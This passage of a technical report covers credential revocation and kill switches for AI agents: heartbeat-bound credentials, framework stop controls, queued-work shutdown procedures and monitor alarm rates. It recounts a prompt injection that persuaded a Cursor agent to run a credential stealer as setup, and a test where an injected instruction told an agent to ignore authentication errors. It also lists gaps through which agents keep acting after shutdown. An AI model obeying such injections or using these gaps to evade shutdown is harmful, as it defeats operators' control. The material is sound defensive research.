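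On 5 June someone added a malicious commit to the durabletask repository on GitHub. The commit added a credential stealer and four configuration files, leaving the program itself unchanged. The configuration files were designed to start the stealer when a developer opened the project in the AI coding tools Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Cursor, or in the code editor VS Code. In Cursor, the attack used a prompt injection that told the agent that running the stealer was a normal part of setting up the project.

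Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. One of them held a tool that other companies used to deploy programs to Microsoft's cloud, so those companies' deployments failed. Kurmi's analysis documents a malicious commit in only one of the 73 repositories, although some news reports described all of them as compromised.

Kurmi links the June commit to the contributor whose credentials the attackers had used in May, and offers three possible explanations:

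- Nobody fully rotated the contributor's credentials after 19 May, so the attackers still had a working GitHub token.
- The contributor opened an infected project, and the malicious program stole a fresh set of credentials.
- The attackers used someone else's token and put the contributor's name on the commit.

Only the first explanation involves a failed rotation. If the second is correct, the rotation may have been done perfectly, but the new credentials went to a machine that later became infected. An operator can guard against this by cleaning every affected machine before putting new credentials on it.

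Other accounts differ in how confidently they present the first explanation. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* suggests that whoever held the credentials in May "plausibly never fully lost them", but acknowledges that its evidence linking the June takedown to a known malicious program is circumstantial. Cloudsmith's *The Miasma worm's path of destruction* says the credentials were probably never fully rotated, but its only evidence is the second attack on the same project. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* states in its summary that the attacker reused unrotated secrets. However, Toulas (2026), in *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware*, notes that nobody has confirmed the theory of an incomplete clean-up.

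Microsoft confirmed much less. It told The Hacker News (2026) that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated potentially malicious content, and had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded it. In the statement, Microsoft didn't explain how the attackers got in or mention reused credentials.

The researchers also differ on what the attackers stole in May. Kurmi describes a PyPI publishing token, while OpenSourceMalware refers to secrets from GitHub's build system. Both could be right if the token was one of those secrets. A PyPI token can't be used to add a commit on GitHub, so if the attackers had only that token in May, they must have obtained another credential before June.

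The same project was attacked twice, probably through the same contributor's account. Incomplete credential rotation is a reasonable explanation, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

### Designs that make revocation easier

An operator can make both kinds of rotation easier by changing how agents get their credentials, but each of these changes still leaves a longer-lived credential somewhere.

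| Design | How to stop one agent | Longer-lived credential that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One key per agent | Revoke that agent's key | The key itself, and the administrator's credential that creates new ones |
| Broker | Block the agent at the broker | The real key, which the broker holds |
| Workload identity | Stop issuing tokens to the agent and wait for the last one to expire | The accounts that can change the agent's program or its permissions |

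Separate keys let the operator stop one agent without stopping the others, and they make it obvious what depends on each key. They don't shorten a key's life, however, so a thief who copies one can use it until somebody revokes it.

Separate keys also create more work. A company with 200 agents that each use three services has 600 keys. Replacing each key every 90 days means almost seven rotations a day, so the company would have to automate them. The automation then needs its own credential that can create and revoke all the others, and that credential needs better protection than any single agent's key.

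A broker keeps the real key away from the agent. The agent sends its request to the broker with a credential that only the broker accepts. The broker checks whether the agent may make that request, adds the real key and forwards the request to the service. A tool gateway can also act as the broker. With a broker on another machine, the agent in Microsoft's test of the Claude Code GitHub Action would have had no model API key to reveal.

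The operator can block an agent at the broker immediately, without waiting for the issuer or affecting other agents. Replacing the real key is also simple, because only one program holds it and the operator can check the broker's log to see which agents rely on it.

A hijacked agent can still ask the broker to do anything the broker permits, so the broker does little to prevent misuse until somebody blocks the agent. The broker's key store is also an attractive target because an attacker who breaks into it gets every agent's keys at once, much as the attackers with ARTEX did when they reached a key vault.

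### Tokens without a stored key

With workload identity, the platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity, so the program doesn't need to store a key. For example, when an agent on a GitHub build server has to publish a package, the build server requests a token, signed by GitHub, that names the repository and the job. The agent presents this token to the package registry, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the token's details with a rule the package's owner has set. If they match, the registry gives the agent a short-lived credential.

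PyPI supports this under the name Trusted Publishing, and Kurmi recommends it as a replacement for long-lived publishing tokens like the one behind the May attack on durabletask. Companies can do something similar on their own servers with SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs identities. SPIRE, the software that implements it, issues certificates that typically last an hour, as Deochake notes in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026). To cut off an agent, the operator stops renewing its certificate and waits for the current one to expire.

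These short-lived credentials didn't protect Red Hat, a software company, in early June 2026. According to Cloudsmith, attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to add a job to the company's build system. The job requested identity tokens from GitHub, which the attackers used to publish 32 malicious package versions on npm. Because the tokens were genuine, the packages had valid proof of where they were built.

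Revoking those tokens would not have stopped the attackers, since the job could request more. Red Hat had to cut off the employee's account and remove the job. OAuth applications have the same weakness. Microsoft saw attackers searching GitHub for client secrets, which can be exchanged repeatedly for new access tokens, so short token lifetimes do little to protect an owner whose client secret has leaked.

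### The cost of shorter lifetimes

Shorter lifetimes reduce the harm from a stolen credential that the thief can't renew, but every agent has to contact the issuer more often, and an outage at the issuer stops agents sooner. This table assumes 1,000 agents that each renew their credential when it expires.

| Lifetime | Renewals per day | Agents that lose access during a ten-minute outage at the issuer |
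|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24,000 | 17 per cent |
| 5 minutes | 288,000 | All |
| 40 seconds | 2,160,000 | All |

Agents can renew early to survive a short outage. With a one-hour token, an agent that renews after 30 minutes always has at least 30 minutes left when an outage begins. With a five-minute token, it never has more than five minutes left.

The last row amounts to 25 renewals a second. A large issuer could handle that, but a company that runs its own small identity server might not want every agent to depend on it every 40 seconds.

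### How heartbeat-bound credentials work

Deochake, of the security company SentinelOne, proposes a way to get a limit of about 40 seconds without separate renewals. In Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials (HBHC), a parent agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat, and its sub-agents must show a recent one whenever they use a service. If the parent stops sending heartbeats, all its sub-agents lose access soon afterwards, even if nobody can contact them or the services they use.

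Deochake's example is a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to fix a company's software. Halfway through, the assistant begins to write insecure code, and the operator shuts it down. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the sub-agents, which Deochake calls zombie agents, could keep uploading and deploying the bad code until the tokens expired.

Each agent has an identity key pair, and calculates two more keys from its private identity key: a second key pair for signing heartbeats, and a secret for creating sub-agents. When a parent p creates a sub-agent c, it makes two calculations:

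sk_c = HDDerive(cdk_p, id_c)

hb_binding_c = H(hpk_p ‖ id_c)

In the first line, the parent derives the sub-agent's private identity key, sk_c, from its own secret, cdk_p, and the sub-agent's name, id_c. The sub-agent can't recover cdk_p from sk_c. In the second line, H is a hash function, which turns its input into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The result ties the sub-agent's credential to the parent's public heartbeat key, hpk_p, so a service will reject heartbeats from any other parent.

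The parent sends one heartbeat in each epoch, a period of length Δh. The epoch's number is the current time divided by Δh, rounded down. The parent combines this number with its public heartbeat key, hashes the result and signs the hash. The complete heartbeat is about 168 bytes.

To use a service, the sub-agent first receives a random challenge from it. The sub-agent signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat, and sends both to the service with its credential. The service then makes four checks:

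1. The heartbeat is recent enough.
2. The parent's signature on the heartbeat is genuine.
3. The binding in the credential matches this parent and this sub-agent.
4. The sub-agent's own signature on the challenge is genuine.

The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public heartbeat key, so it can make these checks without contacting any issuer. The challenge prevents a thief from reusing a recorded reply.

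The four checks don't prove that the parent issued the credential, because anyone who knows the parent's public key can calculate the binding. A stranger with a copy of a fresh heartbeat could invent a sub-agent and pass all four, so the service must also verify a signature on the credential itself. The OAuth version of the design does this, since it puts the binding inside an ordinary signed token.

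### The 40-second limit

The first check compares the heartbeat's epoch with the current one. The service refuses the heartbeat if:

current epoch − heartbeat epoch > W_max / Δh

W_max is the maximum heartbeat age the service allows. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every ten seconds. If W_max is 30 seconds, the service accepts each heartbeat during the epoch it belongs to and the next three.

Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat at 12:00:00, and the operator stops the parent one second later. The service accepts that heartbeat for four ten-second epochs, until 12:00:40, so the sub-agents keep access for 39 seconds after the parent stops. If the operator had stopped the parent at 12:00:09, the sub-agents would have kept access for 31 seconds.

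The general limit is:

W_z ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

W_z is how long a sub-agent can keep working after its parent has stopped, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. With perfectly matched clocks, the limit is 30 + 10 + 0 = 40 seconds. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings. In a test with shorter settings, a sub-agent two levels below the stopped agent kept access for 8.16 seconds against a limit of 8 seconds. The excess may reflect measurement timing more than a design flaw.

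A service whose clock is behind accepts old heartbeats for longer. Deochake measured 70 seconds of acceptance when the clock was 30 seconds behind. A service whose clock is ahead rejects heartbeats too early and may lock out agents that have done nothing wrong. The design therefore requires accurate clocks instead of a constant network connection, which is usually an easier requirement to meet.

### A 90-fold improvement over what?

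Deochake reports that heartbeats shorten the time a sub-agent can keep working by a factor of 90, from the full life of a one-hour token to 40 seconds. The improvement is much smaller when the baseline is a credential that already expires quickly or a service that checks with the issuer.

| Alternative | Its worst case | Improvement with heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, checked locally | 3,600 seconds | 90-fold |
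| Five-minute certificate | 300 seconds | 7.5-fold |
| Issuer's answer, cached for a minute | 60 seconds | 1.5-fold |

Operators rarely stop an agent at the worst possible moment, just after its credential is issued or renewed. If they stop it at a random moment, a one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average and a five-minute certificate has two and a half minutes. With heartbeats, the average is about 35 seconds, a 51-fold improvement over the token and about a fourfold improvement over the certificate.

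The third alternative works only while the service can contact the issuer, so heartbeats are clearly better when it can't. Heartbeats also take less work for the parent than separate renewals do for an issuer. The parent signs one heartbeat every ten seconds, whether it has ten sub-agents or 10,000. Sending it to 1,000 sub-agents takes only about 17 kilobytes a second.

A company that adopts heartbeats gradually could make revocation slower during the transition. Deochake suggests giving tokens a long life, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat now controls when access ends. A service that hasn't added the heartbeat check would ignore that part of the token and accept it for the full 24 hours. Keeping token lifetimes short would be safer until every service has been upgraded.

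### Tests with live agents

Deochake also tested the design with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agents read and edited files, reviewed code, queried a database and ran commands in an isolated environment. These tests used shorter settings, with a limit of 20 seconds instead of the recommended 40.

In the main test, Deochake stopped a parent agent while its five sub-agents were working continuously. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the sub-agents made another 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended, and the tokens would have stayed valid for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made another 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

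The agents worked at about four calls a second in both cases, so heartbeats reduced the damage only by ending it sooner. At that rate, five agents with the recommended settings could make about 160 calls in the 40 seconds after their parent stopped. That might be acceptable for agents that review code, but 160 payments or deletions would be a serious incident.

The paper's abstract reports "zero post-revocation tool calls" under prompt injection, but that count excludes calls an agent can make before its last heartbeat gets too old. In that test, an injected instruction told an agent to ignore authentication errors and continue. When the only defence was a set of rules for the model's behaviour, the agent made 20 more calls. With heartbeats, it tried 10 more, and the services refused them all. The test convincingly supports the main point, that a service can refuse an agent whatever the agent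 has been persuaded to do.

Another test had 49 agents on four levels, and stopping the one at the top cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. This deals with the problem South raised of extending a revocation down a chain of delegated tokens. However, each call takes longer to check as levels are added, because the service has more signatures to verify.

In the test, heartbeats added only 0.71 per cent to the time agents needed for five tasks, because the model took far longer to generate each call than the service took to check it.

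### When legitimate agents lose access

A sub-agent can't use services without recent heartbeats, so lost messages can stop agents that nobody meant to revoke. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 epochs and counted how often this happened.

| Heartbeats lost | Legitimate attempts refused |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.15 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 0.39 per cent |
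| 30 per cent | 1.24 per cent |

A sub-agent that has already received heartbeats must miss four in a row before a service refuses it. With 10 per cent of messages lost, the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 per cent, well below the simulated 0.15 per cent. The difference probably comes from the start of the simulation, when a sub-agent that misses its first heartbeat has no older one to use. This would add about 0.11 percentage points over 100 epochs. If so, a parent could prevent most of these refusals by giving each sub-agent a heartbeat when creating it.

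The operator can also send each heartbeat by two separate routes, which cut refusals at 10 per cent loss to 0.01 per cent. Deochake got the same figure by giving sub-agents heartbeats for the next three epochs in advance. However, a sub-agent with a 30-second supply can keep working for up to 30 seconds longer after its parent stops, which raises the limit from 40 seconds to about 70. The operator could cancel unused heartbeats by replacing the parent's heartbeat key, but only at services that are still connected.

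The simulation assumes that messages are lost independently, but real networks often lose many together. If the parent crashes or its connection fails for more than 40 seconds, all its sub-agents stop at once. A service can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate shutdown. Deochake accepts this, arguing that a rogue agent may do irreversible harm. As with gateways that fail closed, unwanted stoppages are easier to accept for agents that move money than for less dangerous work, where five-minute credentials may be enough.

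### A stolen key or a hijacked parent

Heartbeats give weaker protection when someone steals a key. Deochake gave a simulated thief a sub-agent's private key and a stored heartbeat. The thief and the real sub-agent could both use the service while the parent was running, and both lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped. Deochake reports this as a 295-fold reduction compared with a one-hour token, although 3,600 seconds divided by 13.2 is about 273. In practice, a thief could keep using the service for as long as the parent ran and new heartbeats were available to copy.

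To cut off only that sub-agent, the parent can stop sending it heartbeats. But every sub-agent of the same parent receives the same heartbeat, which doesn't name its recipient, so a thief who can copy one from another sub-agent will still pass the service's checks. The risk is greater if sub-agents pass heartbeats on to each other, one of the delivery methods Deochake suggests. Stopping the parent is more reliable, but it also stops every other sub-agent.

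The design fails if a thief gets the parent's private heartbeat key, because the thief can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, even after the parent is shut down. Every service must then stop trusting the corresponding public key, so the operator again depends on revocation messages that may arrive late or not at all.

Deochake proposes keeping the heartbeat key in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can sign messages without revealing the key. The enclave would need to protect the parent's identity key too, because anyone who has it can calculate the heartbeat key. An enclave doesn't prevent misuse by software that is already allowed to request signatures, so an attacker who takes control of the parent agent may be able to keep requesting heartbeats from the enclave without seeing the key.

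A parent that misbehaves without theft poses the same problem, since its heartbeats continue and its sub-agents keep their access. HBHC doesn't detect misbehaviour and can't force the parent to stop. The 40 seconds begin only when someone has noticed the problem and shut the parent down.

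## Kill switches for agents that delegate and queue work

To stop an agent, an operator can cut its access to the language model, end its process, block it at a tool gateway or revoke its credentials. Vendors call several of these controls "kill switches". Any one of them may be enough for an agent that works alone, but if an agent has started sub-agents or scheduled jobs, those may keep running without it.

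| What the operator cuts | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The agent's planning of further steps | Commands already running, queued jobs, sub-agents with another model account |
| Process | The agent's own program | Sub-agents on other machines, queued jobs, anyone with a copy of its credentials |
| Tool gateway | New calls through that gateway | Calls that bypass the gateway, work the tools accepted earlier |
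| Credentials | New requests with those credentials, once every service refuses them | Requests with credentials derived from them, jobs that run under another identity |
| Sub-agents | The delegated tasks | The main agent, which can start more sub-agents |
| Queued jobs | Work waiting to run | The main agent, which can add more jobs |

An operator who clears the queue while the agent is still running may find new jobs there a minute later.

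### What the products cut

When Okta, which sells software for managing logins, announced its kill switch for AI agents, it said it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent strayed from its task. Its support page describes a slower procedure, in which an administrator has to disable three things by hand: the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but any it already has stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them separately. Disabling the authorization server also stops any other agents that use it from getting tokens.

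Unusual behaviour doesn't trigger this switch. Okta plans automatic triggers, but for now it advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and a written procedure for their staff.

Okta has since added a faster switch. Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a "Runtime Kill Switch" that reached customers' preview environments on 2 December. It works for agents linked to Okta's Agent Gateway, a tool gateway that also acts as a broker and keeps the tools' credentials inside Okta. When an administrator deactivates such an agent, the gateway refuses its requests, usually within seconds, even if the agent's access token hasn't expired. An administrator still has to deactivate the agent, and the switch doesn't affect calls that bypass the gateway.

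Short-lived tokens can cut off access without a gateway, but more slowly. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), an AI-written news summary, describes a test of Okta with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. After an administrator withdrew a user's permission to use an agent, Okta refused new requests in about one second, and tokens already issued expired in under five minutes. An agent making five calls a second could make up to 1,500 more calls in that time. In principle, access could continue for almost ten minutes if nothing rechecks the user's permission when the agent exchanges its initial five-minute approval for a five-minute token. The extra steps added about 0.6 seconds to a request that took about 30 seconds.

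GitHub's emergency controls act only on credentials. They used to affect all of a user's credentials at once, but in August 2026, GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* announced that administrators could choose one type, such as personal access tokens or SSH keys, for one user or a whole company. Administrators can remove those credentials' access to the company's resources or, in some cases, delete the credentials. GitHub records each action in its audit log and emails the affected users.

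Revoking credentials by type helps if a coding agent uses a developer's personal access token while the developer works with an SSH key. An administrator can delete the token without affecting the developer's own access. If both use personal access tokens, revoking by type stops both.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions a product that acts on the process instead. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, runs each agent in an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. The agent would have difficulty tampering with a control on another machine. But isolating the agent can't recall a job it has already sent to an outside service.

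A central switch also can't reach some accounts. SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026) reports Orchid's finding that companies created two-thirds of their nonhuman accounts inside individual applications, where standard identity tools can't manage them. Orchid sells a product for finding such accounts, so the figure deserves some caution. Even if the share were much lower, an operator would still have to disable some accounts one application at a time.

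### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the model, calls the tools and offers controls to pause or cancel a task. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small fixed programs instead of a language model, so the results depend only on the framework. Each program recorded exactly when a tool took effect.

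In all six frameworks, a tool could take effect after the framework had confirmed that the task was cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, which kept running after the framework stopped waiting for it. Three of the frameworks cancelled the same tool cleanly when Khan wrote it in Python's asynchronous style, which lets a framework interrupt it. The JavaScript version of LangGraph failed even with an asynchronous tool. Whether cancellation works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote the tool, which the operator usually can't see.

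Time limits worked better in some frameworks. LlamaIndex passed the test. OpenAI's framework doesn't let developers set its time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so they learn of the problem before using the agent. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and taken effect.

The five frameworks that can pause for human approval before an action had a different fault. When an agent started several actions in the same step and one needed approval, the framework paused that action but let the others go ahead. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find the limits of this fault. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause took effect before anyone had decided whether to approve the paused action, but none of the 694 later actions did.

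A fault like this matters only if models start such actions together. In ten tasks that Khan wrote to make this possible, GPT-4o started them together in 14 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent. With live models in unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs produced an effect during a pause. But on an existing set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, and the fault appeared only when a prompt injection caused it. The rates for newer models may differ, but the frameworks' behaviour doesn't depend on the model. Khan also found 13 public incident reports of cancellation failures and repeated actions, so some of these faults have affected real users.

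Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs that must survive crashes. A job that sent no progress reports still took effect after it was cancelled. When the same job sent regular reports, it received the cancellation and stopped, because Temporal delivers cancellations in its replies to those reports.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a program outside the framework that must approve every action before it takes effect. SoundGate holds actions during a pause and refuses them after a cancellation. It blocked all the faults in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't stop a tool's action that bypasses it.

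### A queued message after a complete stop

Zhu and Wang describe how an agent can still cause an effect after an operator has done everything that seems necessary:

1. The agent reserves something with an outside provider and puts a message in a queue, telling a remote worker to complete the reservation.
2. The operator cancels the agent's task, and the system confirms the cancellation.
3. The operator revokes the token the agent started with.
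4. The operator checks that the agent's process has ended.
5. The remote worker reads the message and completes the reservation.

Suppose the reservation is for 40 hotel rooms and the message tells the worker to pay for them. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and kills the process. The company still pays for the rooms, because the queue had already accepted the message and the worker doesn't need the agent's token to finish the job.

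Waiting longer before declaring success wouldn't solve this, because a message may sit in a queue for hours. Checking each system separately wouldn't either, because the checks can miss a message in transit. One provider may correctly report that it has nothing waiting to go out, then send a message. Another may correctly report that it has received nothing, just before that message arrives.

### How Zhu and Wang close the gap

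Zhu and Wang propose a shutdown procedure that tracks the original source of an agent's authority, such as a user or a company. They call this source a root and number each period of its authority. Suppose the agent works under period 7. The procedure has four main steps.

1. **Stop new authority.** The issuer ends period 7 in its permanent records. From then on, it refuses to create, extend or delegate authority under that number. It also fixes the list of services to check and of messages already on their way.
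2. **Install barriers where effects happen.** Every service that could complete a payment, change a file or run a job starts refusing requests under period 7. The service must check at the last moment before the action becomes final, since a check on arrival would miss a job that was already waiting.
3. **Account for work in transit.** Each message between systems has its own identifier. The procedure matches every message sent with a record that the receiver accepted it, refused it or let it expire. If the receiver accepted it, someone must then account for the job it created.
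4. **Report the result.** Each service signs a report, and a program combines the reports into one of three answers: stopped, not stopped or unknown.

"Not stopped" means there is evidence of remaining work, such as an open job. "Unknown" means evidence is missing, for example because a service hasn't installed its barrier or can't list its jobs. If there is evidence of remaining work and other evidence is missing, the program answers "not stopped". It never changes either answer to "stopped" just because time has passed.

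A service may still carry out an action after the issuer ends period 7 but before the service installs its barrier. The service must record that the action was completed before the barrier. "Stopped" therefore means only that nothing more can happen under the old authority. Earlier actions may not have been undone, and parts of the system may still be running.

The barriers and reports resemble C4 and C5, the last two of the six stages described earlier, which concern the gateways' receipts and the absence of later effects. Zhu and Wang also cover work that moves between providers, and work that started before the revocation and needs no further call from the agent.

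### The 17 test cases

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 prepared cases. In the most informative ones, a worker scheduled an action before the operator intervened, confirmed the cancellation, and then tried to complete the action.

| Intervention | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted |
| New authority stopped, but no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
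| New authority stopped and barrier installed | 2 | Refused |
| The same, followed by a restart | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a process still holding old records | 1 | Refused |

The comparison shows that the barrier prevented the late action, since stopping new authority alone did not. Two further cases had missing evidence and ended as "unknown", and two with an open job or an unaccounted message ended as "not stopped". The other six tested the handling of records, shared authority and repeated requests. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. A separately written checker produced the same result in every case and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

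These results show that the program follows its own rules, but not how well the procedure would work with real services, because every case ran on local software and the "actions" were only entries in a record. The researchers also wrote the cases and the expected answers. They did not test revoking a token or ending a process as separate interventions, so the full example with the queued message is a logical argument, not an observed result. The tests also give little evidence of how quickly a shutdown would work across several companies.

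The largest practical obstacle is compiling a complete list of services. The proof that "stopped" is always correct assumes that the operator has listed every service and every route between them. An unlisted route can make the answer wrong. If a listed service offers no barrier or job records, the answer stays at "unknown". Most operators would probably see "unknown" often at first, but it would still be more useful than a false confirmation because it identifies the service they need to call.

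### Stopping work without cutting off other users

An operator who tries to avoid leftover work may stop agents that still have permission from someone else. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can branch and merge, so one sub-agent may receive authority from several others.

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes revoking a single link between two agents. Suppose a company's scheduling agent and billing agent both delegate work to a calendar agent, which delegates some of it to an email agent. If the operator withdraws the scheduling agent's permission to use the calendar agent, the calendar and email agents should both keep their authority, because the billing agent still authorises them. A simple cascade would cut off the calendar agent and everything below it.

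VERA treats the agents as points in a graph and each delegation as an arrow. An agent has authority if it can trace at least one unbroken path back to a trusted source. When an operator revokes link e in graph G, the agents that lose authority are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents with at least one such path, and the backslash means removing the second set from the first. In the example, every agent still has a path after the operator revokes the scheduling agent's link, so T is empty. If the billing agent had never delegated to the calendar agent, T would contain the calendar and email agents.

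The formula also covers agents that a narrower cascade would miss. If the email agent belonged to another company, the first company's system might stop only its own agents and leave the email agent running.

When an operator revokes several links at once, the effects need to be calculated together. If the operator revokes the links from both the scheduling agent and the billing agent, each revocation checked separately appears to affect no agents, because the other link still exists. Together, they cut off the calendar and email agents. In randomly generated graphs, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one affected agent in about 21 per cent of 39,991 sampled groups of revocations. An operator shutting down several agents in an emergency should therefore submit all the links together.

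Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. Agents shared a sub-agent in 13 of the 25. The researchers then simulated 320 revocations in which the sub-agent had another source of authority. In all 320, VERA preserved the sub-agent and the simple cascade cut it off. These outcomes follow from the two rules, so the more useful result is that agents shared sub-agents at all. However, the researchers chose the workflows themselves, and the frequency of sharing in ordinary companies may be quite different.

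For 1,000 agents, VERA took about a millisecond to calculate which ones had lost authority and 230 milliseconds to verify the signed evidence. VERA doesn't deliver the revocation, so the failures in the 16-host test could still occur.

VERA's rule suits an operator who wants to withdraw one agent's permission to use another. It doesn't suit cases where the shared agent itself is misbehaving. The billing agent's link would keep a hijacked calendar agent running, so the operator should revoke the calendar agent entirely. The rule also assumes that one source of authority is enough. If a payment needs approval from two agents, it should stop when either approval is withdrawn.

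A shared agent that may keep working still shouldn't finish the stopped agent's jobs without a new decision. In Zhu and Wang's procedure, a job can continue only if another root could authorise exactly the same remaining work on its own. The system then replaces the job's old authority with the new one in a single recorded step. Without this check, the calendar agent could complete the scheduling agent's unwanted bookings just because the billing agent also uses the calendar agent.

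### Who should trigger the switch

Software can stop an agent much sooner than a person can, but it will also stop some agents that have done nothing wrong.

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false when harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, one of which causes serious harm. A monitor that detects 95 per cent of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones will raise about 50 false alarms a day and, on most days, one real one, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms will be real.

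If the monitor automatically revokes the agent's credentials and each false alarm costs 30 minutes of lost work, the company loses 25 hours a day. If it suspends the agent and a person takes two minutes to clear each false alarm, the loss is 100 minutes. Acting at once is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × F

Here p is the chance that an alarm is real, H is the harm prevented by acting before a person can respond, and F is the loss from stopping a harmless agent. With these invented numbers, automatic revocation is worthwhile only if H exceeds about 26 hours of work. The threshold for automatic suspension is about an hour and three-quarters, because F is much smaller for suspension.

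The operator should usually suspend the agent first and revoke its credential after a person has looked at the evidence. A stolen credential is an exception, because suspending the agent does not stop a thief from using the credential on another computer. In that case, the operator should revoke or quarantine the credential itself.

Blocking an agent at the tool gateway is safer than pausing it in its framework, because a framework pause may let other actions in the same step go ahead, as Khan's tests showed. Resuming after a false alarm can also cause damage. In both versions of LangGraph, a step that performed an action and then asked for approval repeated the action when it resumed. If that action is a payment, a false alarm could lead to paying twice, unless the payment service recognises the duplicate.

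Some companies already offer graded responses, such as Orchid's, which range from adjusting an agent's permissions to removing all of them. In *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, Anthony (2026) interprets the choice through examples from Bhakti Pitre, who works on AI security at the software company ServiceNow. Pitre would pause and investigate an agent that stops producing results, but would "pull the plug" on one that has permission to give 10 per cent discounts and starts giving 100 per cent after a prompt injection. ServiceNow's software also shows which business processes depend on an agent, which helps an operator estimate F before stopping it.

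In the discount example, a gateway can compare each discount with the 10 per cent limit and refuse any that exceed it, without a monitor that judges behaviour. Such a refusal is much better evidence of a problem than a statistical anomaly, so it can reasonably trigger automatic suspension. Vague signals, such as an unusual choice of tool, are better left to a person unless the agent can do something expensive or irreversible.

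### An ordered shutdown

Suppose a company has a refund agent with three sub-agents. One reads customer records, another sends refunds through a payment provider, and the third translates messages. The support team also uses the translation agent. The refund agent has scheduled a job for 18:00 to send the day's remaining refunds. At 17:50, a gateway rule blocks a refund larger than the original order. Nothing suggests that the agent's credentials were stolen.

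1. **Suspend.** The gateway automatically blocks the refund agent and the two sub-agents that only it uses. It also refuses the agent's new requests to the translator, while the support team's requests continue. The scheduler pauses the 18:00 job. An operator can reverse all of this if the alarm is false.
2. **Confirm.** The operator reads the refused request and recent refunds, and decides that the agent is misbehaving. The operator also saves the list of its sub-agents, jobs and unfinished messages, which may disappear with the process.
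3. **Stop new authority.** The authorization server issues no more tokens to the agent or the two sub-agents, and the scheduler accepts no more jobs from them.
4. **Install a barrier at the payment provider.** The provider refuses any refund under the agent's old authority, including those already waiting. If it has no such control, the operator may have to revoke the whole refund key, which could also stop refunds by human staff.
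5. **Revoke credentials.** The operator revokes refresh tokens first and then access tokens. The scheduled job may have a credential of its own, so the operator revokes that too. For the translator, the operator revokes only the link from the refund agent and cancels any translations it requested.
6. **End the processes and delete the job.** With heartbeat credentials, the sub-agents would lose access soon after the refund agent's process ended. The scheduled job might not need a heartbeat, so the operator still has to delete it.
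7. **Account for every refund.** The list from step 2 has 20 refund requests. The provider completed 14 before the barrier, refused five and hasn't answered about one.
8. **Report the result.** The correct answer is "unknown" until the provider explains what happened to the last request. If it is still waiting and could go through, the answer becomes "not stopped". If the provider refused it, or completed it before the barrier, and every other check has passed, the answer becomes "stopped".

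If an agent can reach the payment provider without going through the gateway, blocking it at the gateway won't prevent further refunds. The operator should instead start by ending the agent's process and revoking its payment credential immediately, even if this loses some records. The operator should also revoke the credential first if a thief has it.

The company may still have to recover money from the 14 completed refunds. Before restarting the agent, it should fix what caused the bad refund and create a new 18:00 job from a list a person has checked. Restoring the old job would send the refunds the shutdown was meant to prevent.

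## How revocation channels can be abused

Anyone who can make an issuer revoke a credential can stop the work that depends on it. Attackers can misuse all the routes to revocation, including report forms, GitHub's automatic messages, administrators' consoles and public revocation servers. Some want to cause an outage. Others want to hide what they have done with a stolen credential, or to make victims afraid to revoke it.

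The best evidence about false reports comes from web certificates, which websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Certificate authorities, which issue these certificates, have agreed with browser makers to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that an outsider has its private key, so they have to judge such reports quickly.

### A forged key

Böck (2017), in *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key*, tested how carefully two large authorities, Symantec and Comodo, checked these reports. Böck registered two domains anonymously, got free test certificates for them from the authorities, and made a fake private key for each.

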